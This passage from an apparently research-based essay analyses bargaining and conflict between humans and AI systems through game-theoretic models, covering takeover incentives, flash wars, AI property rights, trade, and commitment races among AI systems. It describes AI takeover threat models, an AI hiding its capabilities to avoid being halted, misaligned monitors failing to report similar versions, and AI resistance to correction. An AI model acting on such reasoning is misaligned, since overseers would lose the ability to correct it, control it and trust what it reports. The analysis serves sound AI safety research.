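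The model assumes that takeovers always succeed, so it suits a very powerful system better than an evenly matched one. Suppose instead that half of all attempts failed and that failure meant shutdown. An attempt would then be worth at most 4.5, and less if fighting caused losses. The system would cooperate when *p* was 10%, but at 20% it would still attack if the losses from fighting were small enough.

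One way to reduce the fear is to ensure that each side could survive a first strike. In *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate*, the physicist Szilard (1958) expected the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union to become more stable once both had rockets that a surprise attack could not destroy. Neither would then need to respond instantly to an accident or a mistake. Backup copies beyond humans' reach could give an AI system similar protection, but humans would no longer be able to shut it down.

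### Flash war

Restraint also takes time, because each side has to find out what the other is doing. Schelling thought a restrained nuclear war might leave only a "brief and busy instant" to decide whether the war was still limited. Twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin the chance of keeping the war limited. Automated weapons might leave much less time.

In a flash war, automated systems escalate the fighting by reacting to each other faster than humans can intervene. The name comes from stock market flash crashes like the one in May 2010. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of the danger in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can call a timeout in a war, as Scharre later told the 80,000 Hours podcast.

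To show why time matters, Scharre cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. Although he thought the chance of a real attack was about 50 percent, he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned the warning. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that language models might be able to weigh the same considerations, though they have escalated in some simulated crises.

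Militaries might automate even if they would rather not, because a slower side could lose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines governments programming red lines into their drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. In this scenario, automated conflicts multiply until they merge into a war that kills almost everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility of states letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

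None of this is certain, and AI could also give leaders more time. Scharre thinks it might provide earlier and more reliable warning of a nuclear attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers escalation somewhat likely to increase in the near term, but leaves open whether AI would help crisis management as much as harm it.

In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a military version of the safeguard that stock exchanges use. A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or scale back its attacks, while continuing surveillance, if a measure of escalation rose too quickly. The measure might combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. They acknowledge that a battlefield, unlike a stock exchange, has no central authority,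 and that an aggressor might learn to stay below the threshold. Each side would also have to trust the other's systems to stop, because a side that paused alone would be vulnerable.

### Could the two sides just talk?

Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so they could agree on limits that neither would have guessed. Schelling believed that focal points matter even in open negotiations, because each side still needs a reason to think that the other won't give way any further. But his tests also suggest that an outsider can create a focal point. In one test, a mediator suggested that the owner of a lost $16 get $11 and the finder get $5, and the two then had to submit compatible claims. All 15 people followed the suggestion.

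Talking helps most when both sides want a limit and need to choose the same one. It is less useful for settling doubts about intentions. In the stag hunt, each side does better if the other holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so an AI system planning total war would promise restraint as readily as one that meant it. Schelling also advised rivals to agree in advance on who would send and receive messages, and on whose authority, which would be difficult for AI systems with no common leadership.

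AI systems may share more focal points with humans than Goldstein expects, since they learn from human writing. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people had tried to choose the same answer as a stranger. The models matched one another about as well as people had on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less well on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help, but the models did as well as people or better when asked to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans.

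Those scores measure how often models agree with each other, not with humans. In a second experiment, closer to Goldstein's problem, two OpenAI models played a game against recorded human choices, in which both players lost points whenever they disagreed about who should get a disk. When the models had no special instructions, the humans averaged 32 points with the larger model and 19 with the smaller one. Dividing up disks is very different from war, but the results count against the idea that humans and AI systems would have no obvious solutions in common.

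### What each side could spare

An AI system needs computing power to pursue almost any goal, so data centres might be the AI side's equivalent of civilians. Humans could spare them as long as the AI side spared cities. But the AI side may also plan its attacks in a data centre, and sparing it would then leave the enemy's fighting strength intact. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), it is unclear how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be even between states, and governments should agree on norms before a war.

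Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, may be easier to spare. Humans could store the weights of captured systems instead of deleting them, much as armies keep prisoners alive. This would matter only to systems that valued their own survival or expected to run again, and threatening to delete a system would have little effect if other copies of it existed.

Goldstein also proposes separating civilian from military AI systems, which would help if each side could check that the other's civilian systems had not taken on military roles. More ambitiously, he suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any war could be about its borders. Schelling's reasoning gives this some support, because a coastline is a conspicuous boundary. But a territory with enough power stations and data centres to satisfy AI systems would make them stronger,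 so humans might refuse it for the same reason that Finland refused Stalin the islands. It would also gather the systems in one place, where humans might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. If the systems kept copies elsewhere, the border would no longer limit the conflict.

Goldstein also suggests, following Szilard, publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster for matched retaliation. In Szilard's 1958 version, Russia would list ten American cities and threaten to demolish one if America used atomic weapons in a local war. Russia would give four weeks' notice so people could leave, and would accept the loss of a Russian city of the same size. If America threatened to destroy two cities for every one it lost, Russia would still answer one for one. If both countries carried this out, neither would have any cities left, so Szilard thought Russia could safely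 ignore America's threat.

Szilard could match cities by population, but there is no obvious way to match a city with a computing cluster. If the AI side valued a cluster twice as much as humans assumed, it would think it had lost twice as much as the humans in an exchange they considered equal. The two sides could negotiate the list of matched targets in advance, but four weeks' notice would be hard to preserve in a war fought at machine speed.

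Making wars easier to limit could also make them easier to start. Schelling observed that a country may prefer not to arrange limits beforehand, because the fear of all-out war deters its rival from starting a small one. The bargaining model also implies this, because the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks as war becomes less destructive. A higher risk of limited war might be worth accepting for a lower risk of total war, because humanity could recover from a limited war, but not if the limits were likely to fail once the fighting began.

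## What peace would give humans once AI no longer needs them

Peace with a much stronger AI side could leave humans with very little. In the two-round example, humans could count on only 0.08 of a unit once power had shifted. They could expect more if the AI side had a reason to share besides avoiding a fight. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could provide one, as long as humans have something AI systems want to buy.

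### Rights for AI systems

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. It can't own anything, people can break their deals with it without penalty, and its owner can take whatever it earns. New criminal penalties would not deter it from attacking humans, because it already expects its owner to delete or retrain it.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would trust a legal right not to be switched off, because such a right benefits AI systems only at humans' expense and humans would be tempted to withdraw it later. They propose instead giving AI systems the private-law rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

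Contracts help because an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a court, the buyer does best by not paying and the seller by not delivering, so nobody trades and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating brings each side 2 and an honest sale brings each side 3, so both honor the contract.

A court could enforce a contract in which humans give an AI system some computing power in exchange for a vaccine design, though it could not enforce a promise by either side not to attack. Each such trade lets both sides gain a little without seizing everything at once.

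Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that humans have. A right to self-improvement or unlimited copying could quickly shift power towards AI systems, and a broad right to privacy would make it harder for humans to judge how strong the systems were.

### How much trade it takes to keep the peace

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, a peaceful side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

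This calculation treats a trade years from now as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but with enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If a party values each trade at a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a party would do better to attack if it valued a trade a year from now at less than about 80% of one today. Larger or more frequent trades would make peace easier to sustain.

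The argument also holds only if nobody can foresee the last trade. On the last day, attacking would yield 5,000 and trading only 3, so each side would expect the other to attack. Each would then do better to attack a day earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present. An AI system that could predict when humans would have nothing left to sell might therefore attack before that day.

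Even when trade is very valuable, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their game with trade is a stag hunt, like the choice between limited and total war. If future trade is worth 5,001, a side should hold back only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will hold back is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law would help here too, by giving judges, police and companies a shared rule that AI systems could expect them to follow.

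The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from studies of humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But the people in these studies still had things to offer each other, so the results are little evidence of what happens when one side has nothing left to offer.

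Dependence could also prevent an attack without any contracts, by making victory worth less. If the AI side needed people to run power stations, and humans needed AI systems to manage supply chains, attacking a peaceful opponent might be worth less to each side than the 3,000 from mutual restraint, and peace would then be an equilibrium. But if attacking were still worth 4,000 to the AI side, it would attack whatever humans did, and humans who foresaw this would attack as well. A new system that can run only on its developer's computers may have good reason to keep the peace at first, but lose that reason once it finds other computers and people to help it.

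### What humans could still sell

Humans might have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every job, because humans could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time or resources on it.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could use its computing power to run a robot that repairs its servers, but that would leave less for finding primes. Suppose a repair would take it an hour of computing, while a human would do the job in return for a vaccine design that takes the system ten minutes to produce. The system would be better off hiring the human, even if the human is much clumsier than the robot. Since there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its computing power than doing repairs.

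The example works because humans don't need AI chips to live, though they do need energy. If the system were short of energy instead, it would use less energy by doing the repair itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

They exclude the most powerful systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". A system far more intelligent than any human could still fall outside this group, because comparative advantage might make humans useful to it. Their proposal therefore depends on how long AI systems need people.

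### Worse off without a war

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as AI stops needing humans. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, whereas earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI compared peace with war.

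Judging what peace would give humans requires two benchmarks. The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before AI, and the disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Humans' disagreement point could be below this baseline, because they might lose a war or AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and materials. Bargaining only ensures that humans get at least their disagreement point, so they could be right to accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than they were before AI.

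In the model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. Some of the letters have different meanings from those in the earlier models.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Humans' share of the resources; the AI side gets 1 − x |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI |
| x_h | The share that makes humans as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | The share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI uses |
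| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help |
| κ | The AI's capability, or how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources |
| α | The AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to humans' payoff, from 0 to 1 |
| p | The AI's bargaining power |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

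Humans' payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but each extra bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff is 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, s is 10 and humans need only a tenth of the resources to match that baseline, so x_h, the share they need, is 0.1.

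If δ is 0.5, humans can expect only 0.316 when bargaining fails. Accepting a deal worth 0.4 would therefore be in their interest, even though it would leave them 37% worse off than before AI.

### What an indifferent AI would pay

Suppose the AI gives no weight to humans' payoff, so α is 0. If it takes all the resources and does without human help, it achieves κθ. If it leaves humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working for it, it achieves κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is above x_h, and they can do the work only if x is at least x̄. Both sides can therefore gain only if

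θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where max means the larger of the two numbers.

Suppose x_h is 0.1 and x̄ is 0.05. Both sides can gain from a deal as long as θ is below 0.9. If θ is 0.8, the AI would give humans at most 0.2 of the resources in return for their help, and any share between 0.1 and 0.2 leaves both better off. If θ is 0.92, the AI would give at most 0.08. Humans would then have a payoff of 0.55, which is below their baseline, so no deal can benefit both.

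Capability (κ) cancels out of the condition because it multiplies both what the AI gets with human help and what it gets without it. An extremely capable AI that still needed people could keep giving them a lot, while a less capable one that didn't need them would not. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still depends on humans, as well as how capable AI is.

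This also answers the argument from comparative advantage. If humans have a comparative advantage at something, θ is below 1, but their help must also be worth more than the share they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise humans' share to at most 1 − θ.

Even when both sides can gain, the AI may keep nearly all the benefit. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, it gives humans only enough to keep them working, or their disagreement point if that is higher. With x̄ at 0.05 and δ at 0.5, humans get 0.39, well below 0.632. This can happen even if θ is 0 and the AI produces nothing without them.

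Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Without alignment, a deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. The gap shows how often bargaining power determined whether the sides reached a possible deal, but both figures depend on the ranges of values chosen and aren't probabilities.

### Leverage from threats

Humans would also have leverage if they could make the AI worse off if negotiations failed. In the model, an indifferent AI will leave humans better off than they were before AI only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h. Once the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), γ alone has to exceed x_h.

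A threat that humans can still carry out may become less effective as the AI improves. Suppose humans could always destroy 2 units of the AI's output. When κ is 10, γ is 0.2, which is enough to secure humans the 0.1 they need. When κ is 1,000, γ is only 0.002, because the same 2 units are a tiny fraction of what the AI can produce.

Salib and Goldstein mention that humans could make the threat larger with a "dead hand" system, which would automatically destroy resources AI systems value if they took over. The system might also give AI systems a reason to disable it first, or to fear that humans would trigger it by mistake. Such a threat could keep humans comfortable, but the relationship would not be a mutualism, because the AI systems would do better without humans.

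### How much the AI would have to care

Once humans have no leverage, they can stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. The model represents this care as α, the weight the AI gives to humans' payoff. Caring about humans differs from intent alignment, because an AI could care how people fare without trying to do what its overseers want.

For a fully independent AI, leaving humans the share x_h means giving up κx_h of its own goal. It gains from doing so only if it gives enough weight to the human payoff of 0.632. The alignment required is therefore at least

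κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632).

With x_h at 0.1, the requirement is 1/1.632, or 0.61, when κ is 10, and 100/100.632, or 0.99, when κ is 1,000. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.73 and 0.996 respectively.

A small flaw in what the AI cares about could matter at these levels. Training might teach it to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as approval ratings. An AI with an α of 0.995 would just meet the minimum for κ = 1,000. But if the stand-in tracked humans' payoff only half as strongly as it should, the effective α would be 0.990, below that minimum.

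The numbers depend on the units used for each side's payoff. Mohseni concludes from them that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows. This conclusion depends on the premise of insatiable goals, meaning that the value the AI puts on extra resources grows without limit relative to their value to humans. The other main results do not depend on this premise.

The premise makes a large difference. The AI gives up a tenth of its resources in both examples, but Mohseni counts the sacrifice as a hundred times larger when κ is 1,000. If the AI's goal kept the value it has when κ is 1, the minimum would stay at 0.14. In the trials where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans had much to lose, the median requirement was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

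An AI might also reach a point where extra resources are almost useless to it. In a version of the model with diminishing returns, the required alignment approaches zero as the last tenth of the resources becomes worthless to the AI, so very slight concern for humans could be enough. This gives developers a reason to try to make AI systems' goals satiable. The model can't show that near-perfect alignment will be necessary, because nobody knows which kind of goals future systems will have.

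### Stopping in time

Humans might try to stop AI development before they lose their leverage. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first, humans can halt the move to more capable, independent AI and keep the deal they have. If they continue, the two sides negotiate a new deal when the AI is stronger. As in Fearon's model of power shifts, the rising side, here the AI, can't be trusted to keep today's terms, but in Mohseni's model humans can stop its rise without a war.

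Humans halt if the later deal would give them less than they have now. Halting is wasteful if some later division of resources would have been better for one side and no worse for the other. If the AI could bind itself in advance to such a division, humans would never halt wastefully. But someone would have to enforce the promise, and the AI might outthink them. Mohseni thinks the promise has the best chance of working if the two sides agree on it while humans can still halt.

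Moderate alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In one worked example, they occurred in 65% of the possible second periods when α was 0 and in 86% when α was 0.8. They fell to 43% at 0.99 and disappeared at 0.998. An AI with an α of 0.8 already gives humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. Humans may therefore be unwilling to let an AI grow stronger even if it is friendly now.

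Humans also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they couldn't tell whether it was aligned. A capable AI could then pretend to be weak. It will do so if it loses less by pretending than what carrying on is worth to it, multiplied by the chance that humans won't detect the pretence. If carrying on is worth 10 and humans detect 30% of attempts, the AI will pretend if it loses less than 7 by doing so. If it loses only 1, humans would have to detect more than 90% of attempts to deter it.

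In this model, aligned AI systems also hide their abilities, because they value both continuing to operate and the benefits humans would get. Concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment, and a test that finds no dangerous abilities may be very weak evidence that a system has none. The result doesn't apply if capable systems are so common that humans would halt even those that looked weak. It also might not apply to an intent-aligned system, which would show its abilities if its overseers wanted it to.

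Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Humans could also pay AI systems to reveal what they can do. If avoiding a halt is worth 10 to a system, the system loses 1 by hiding its capabilities whether or not it is caught, and humans detect 30% of attempts, then hiding is worth 6 on average. A payment worth more than 6 would make honesty the better choice. Property rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose would let the system keep the money.

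### How misaligned variants could spread

Developers will probably run many versions of an AI system, and some may keep more resources for themselves than others. Mohseni assumes that each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned version leaves humans a share x_a, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing and so grows faster unless someone penalizes it. Monitors could confiscate its resources, its developer could retire it, or its customers could leave.

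If monitors catch a misaligned version with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, it loses a fraction σq on average. Misaligned versions spread if σq is less than x_a, the share that aligned versions leave humans. If that share is 0.1 and monitors take half the resources of each misaligned version they catch, they must catch at least 20% of misaligned versions to stop them spreading. The required detection rate rises with the share that aligned versions leave humans.

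The danger is greater if AI systems do the monitoring, because misaligned monitors may not report others like themselves. Suppose monitors would catch 40% of misaligned versions if every monitor were aligned, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of monitoring done by misaligned versions. Misaligned versions then die out if they hold less than half of the AI population's resources, because the penalties outweigh their advantage, but take over if they hold more than half. At 60%, for example, the detection rate is 16% and the expected penalty is 0.08, less than the 0.1 that a misaligned version saves by giving humans nothing. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

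One very generous AI wouldn't solve the problem. If it gave humans what they needed, other AI systems that cared about humans would have less reason to contribute, and would grow faster by keeping their resources.

Today, AI versions spread mainly because developers release them and customers choose them. This gives humans a powerful way to penalize bad versions, provided they notice which ones are bad. The assumption about growth better fits a future in which AI systems control resources and use them to run more copies of themselves, which is a reason to be careful about allowing them to do so.

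### Which humans would have leverage

Even if AI systems still need human help, most people may gain little from it. Suppose two identical groups can both supply what an AI needs. Each can win the contract by asking slightly less than the other, so they undercut each other until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. In Mohseni's model, this happens however much the AI depends on what they supply.

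Competition among human suppliers is a serious problem for the argument from comparative advantage. An AI might need people to repair its servers, but if millions of people could do it, none of them could demand much. To keep the gains from trade, suppliers would need to control something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, or form a coalition that refused to lower its price.

Governments might create a chokepoint by controlling chips and data centres. This would preserve some human leverage, but the leverage would belong to whoever controlled the chokepoint. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the supply and stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ exceeds 0.92. To stay above theirs, the other 95% need an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

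The gap comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails. If they had the same bargaining power and the same amount to lose as the elite, they would need no alignment when θ was 0.5. Whether a chokepoint protects everyone thus depends partly on arrangements among humans, such as whether voters can remove the people who control it.

### Could humans stay safe anyway?

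Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have lived in much larger hosts for over a billion years. Mohseni argues that the weaker partner survives in these cases because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. A partner that is no longer needed can decline or disappear. One microbe lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

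Economic growth could greatly reduce the resources needed to support humans. If s rose to 1,000, humans could be as well off as before AI with a thousandth of the resources. Mohseni agrees that this would reduce the alignment required. If s grew as fast as κ, the requirement would stay at 0.73 even for an AI with all the bargaining power. But a fully independent AI that didn't care about humans and had nothing to fear from them would still gain by taking the last thousandth. Humans also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

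AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, δ is 0 and humans keep their baseline. Humans would be worse off only if the AI wanted resources they had, as an AI with insatiable goals would. Barnett's peaceful outcome is therefore possible, but it depends on the AI having modest goals, and humans would have no leverage if those goals changed.

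Humans may want to be able to correct the AI, as well as wanting resources. The AI then has to care about them enough to accept correction. Suppose this control makes up 30% of what humans value, they would correct the AI half the time, and the AI has achieved 80% of its goal. If the AI has all the bargaining power, α must be at least 0.57, or at least 0.73 if humans would always correct it. Better oversight therefore gives the AI more reason to resist, whether or not its goals are insatiable.

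Law might protect humans even after they stopped being useful. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein also rely on law, but in their model both sides obey it because they profit from further trade. Mohseni points out that the profit from trading with humans disappears as AI becomes independent.

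A law that survived this change would need an enforcer able to restrain very powerful AI systems. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the restraint is built into the AI systems themselves, it is a form of alignment. And if AI remains a tool that does whatever its owners want, everyone else depends on how much the owners care about them.

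## Why very capable AI systems might still fight one another

If AI systems come to hold most of the world's power, what happens to humans will depend partly on how those systems settle their disputes. One hopeful view is that they would rarely fight because, unlike human rivals, two AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other until each knew the other's strength, goals and commitments. They could then do a "value handshake", jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out the terms of their treaty.

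Suppose two evenly matched systems dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy resources worth 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting. A shared successor that divided the resources equally between their goals would be worth 50 to each, and neither would have to trust the other afterwards.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, take this hope seriously but don't think it is enough. Inspection and binding promises would remove only some causes of conflict, and AI systems might be able to start wars before they could inspect one another or make binding promises.

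### The causes of conflict between rational agents

The list of causes comes from Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second part of the series. A rational agent here is one that does whatever it expects to serve its goals best, given what it believes. Such agents can end up in costly conflict in six ways:

- Private information: an agent can't or won't reveal how strong or determined it is.
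- Inability to commit: a settlement would suit everyone, but someone would later gain by breaking it.
- Indivisible goods: the agents can't share the prize and can't draw lots for it.
- A bad equilibrium: each fights because it correctly expects the other to, although a peaceful equilibrium exists.
- Miscoordination: each hopes for a peaceful outcome, but their choices don't fit together.
- Fear of being punished for cooperating: an agent refuses to cooperate because it thinks the other might penalise cooperation.

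Clifton considers the last cause implausible and the bad equilibrium unlikely. Indivisible goods are mostly a commitment problem, as in the earlier case of the off-switch. If the two systems above drew lots for sole control of something worth 100, the loser could still expect 40 from a war, so the lottery would prevent a war only if both were bound to accept the result.

Clifton argues by elimination that the list is complete. The argument first assumes that the agents are in equilibrium. If they fight even though an efficient equilibrium exists, they are in an inefficient one. If no efficient equilibrium exists, either everyone knows all the relevant facts or someone has private information.

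In a theorem published in 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues showed that agents who all know the facts have an equilibrium for any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, provided they can make their promises conditional on each other's promises and can act on a shared random signal. If agents who all know the facts have no such equilibrium, they must be unable to commit or unable to randomise in these ways. Private information can prevent such an equilibrium only if it stays hidden, because revealing it would return the agents to the case in which everyone knows the facts.

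If the agents are not in equilibrium, at least one has misjudged what another will do. Either each was aiming for an efficient outcome and they failed to reach one, or at least one agent wasn't aiming for an efficient outcome at all.

The argument is informal but hard to fault, since each step divides the possibilities into a case and its opposite. It doesn't show how often each cause would operate, and it leaves out software faults and systems that don't pursue their goals consistently. Fearon's theory of war between states covers the first three causes but not miscoordination, because Fearon assumed that parties would find a good equilibrium if there was one.

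### Revealing secrets on conditions

Sometimes, if agents can prove how strong they are, every agent's strength becomes known. The strongest agents reveal their strength to get better terms. Anyone who stays silent is then clearly not among the strongest, so the next strongest have nothing to gain from silence either, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker group in turn. Economists call this unravelling.

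Disclosure can't be relied on to prevent conflict when proof of strength would also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 makes a single offer without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 has a vulnerable spot in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would find out which.

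Suppose the territory is worth 100, each country would lose 10 by fighting, and country 2 is strong enough to win 70% of the time. War is then worth 60 to country 2 and 20 to country 1. Attacking country 2's vulnerable spot would gain country 1 another 20, but attacking the wrong spot would lose it 30, so it won't guess. If country 2 let the inspectors in, country 1 would offer it 60, which is no better than war, and then attack the vulnerable spot. Country 2 therefore keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a weak army is likely enough, it makes a low offer, and they fight.

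Conditional disclosure avoids this problem. Country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has first committed not to use what it learns about the vulnerable spot and to divide the territory according to the odds. Country 2 then gets 70 and country 1 gets 30, which is 10 more for each than in a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an efficient equilibrium always exists when agents can make their disclosures and actions conditional on each other's commitments. In this equilibrium, each agent commits to revealing its secrets and playing its part if the others have made matching commitments. If an agent hasn't made one, the others keep their secrets from it and jointly punish it.

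Computer programs could cooperate by reading each other's code. The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a trivial difference in code would stop two programs that would both otherwise cooperate. A more robust program, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. Without the small chance of cooperating unconditionally, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

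DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this to agents with private information. In their version, an agent can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by cheating, where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

An agent that shows another its code could give away its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what each agent should do. If one tries to send out something that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

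### What could still go wrong

No AI system today can make its commitments credible to another by showing its code. It would have to prove that the code it showed was what controlled it. Systems from different developers might also be unable to read one another's commitments unless the developers had planned for this, because the commitments could be spread across billions of numbers in a neural network.

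Clifton points out that AI systems might become able to start destructive wars well before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. Early systems would then be little better than humans at avoiding war. Even systems that knew how to become more transparent might put it off, because a rival could get ahead while they did the work.

Some limits on what AI systems can learn about one another may also remain, however much progress is made. The only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation of AI systems is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do.

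Advanced systems might overcome most of these obstacles, which concern private information and commitment. They could still miscoordinate, because two systems that know everything about each other's strength and goals, and keep every promise, can make promises that clash.

### Two demands for 70

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units. Each makes a binding choice to demand 70 or to yield before learning the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

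| | B demands 70 | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 70** | 0 / 0 | 70 / 30 |
| **A yields** | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 |

If A thinks B will yield with probability *q*, A expects 70*q* from demanding and 50*q* + 30(1 − *q*), or 30 + 20*q*, from yielding. Demanding is better when *q* is above 0.6. If each system thinks the other is 70% likely to yield, each expects 49 from demanding and 44 from yielding, so both demand 70 and get nothing.

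Both systems were rational, and neither had anything to hide about its strength. They made incompatible commitments because each had to commit while unsure what the other would do. Accurate beliefs wouldn't necessarily prevent a clash. The game has an equilibrium in which each system yields 60% of the time and knows that the other does too. They still clash in 16% of cases, and each gets an average payoff of 42.

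Larger demands make a clash more likely. If the demand were 90 instead of 70, a system that yielded to it would get only 10, so demanding would be better than yielding whenever the other system was more than 20% likely to yield.

### Commitment races

If B can see A's commitment before making its own, A has a large advantage. Once A is bound to demand 70, B can take 30 or get nothing, so it takes 30. Each system therefore has an incentive to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that this could push AI systems into binding themselves before thinking carefully. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

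An agent that predicts what its rival will commit to, and adjusts its own plans to fit, is effectively moving second even if it acts first. Learning about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage, and an agent may prefer to commit without doing so.

Commitments need not be greedy to cause conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely but define bullying by different rules of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got.

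These rules can conflict. Suppose A can use all 100 units of a resource, while B can use no more than 50. The Nash rule gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each two thirds of the most it could use, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If each system insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent AI systems might not see disaster coming in time, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. AI systems could also make themselves unable to back down by editing their own code. Humans can't do this, so the fact that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among humans may not carry over to AI. Kokotajlo doesn't think disaster is the default outcome and isn't certain the problem is a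 big one.

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent systems would not need to rush to commit before their rivals. Each could refuse to look at the other's commitment until it had made a sensible one itself. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. A system might still gain by giving in to rivals that had locked in their demands without foreseeing this strategy, so locking in a demand early could still be advantageous.

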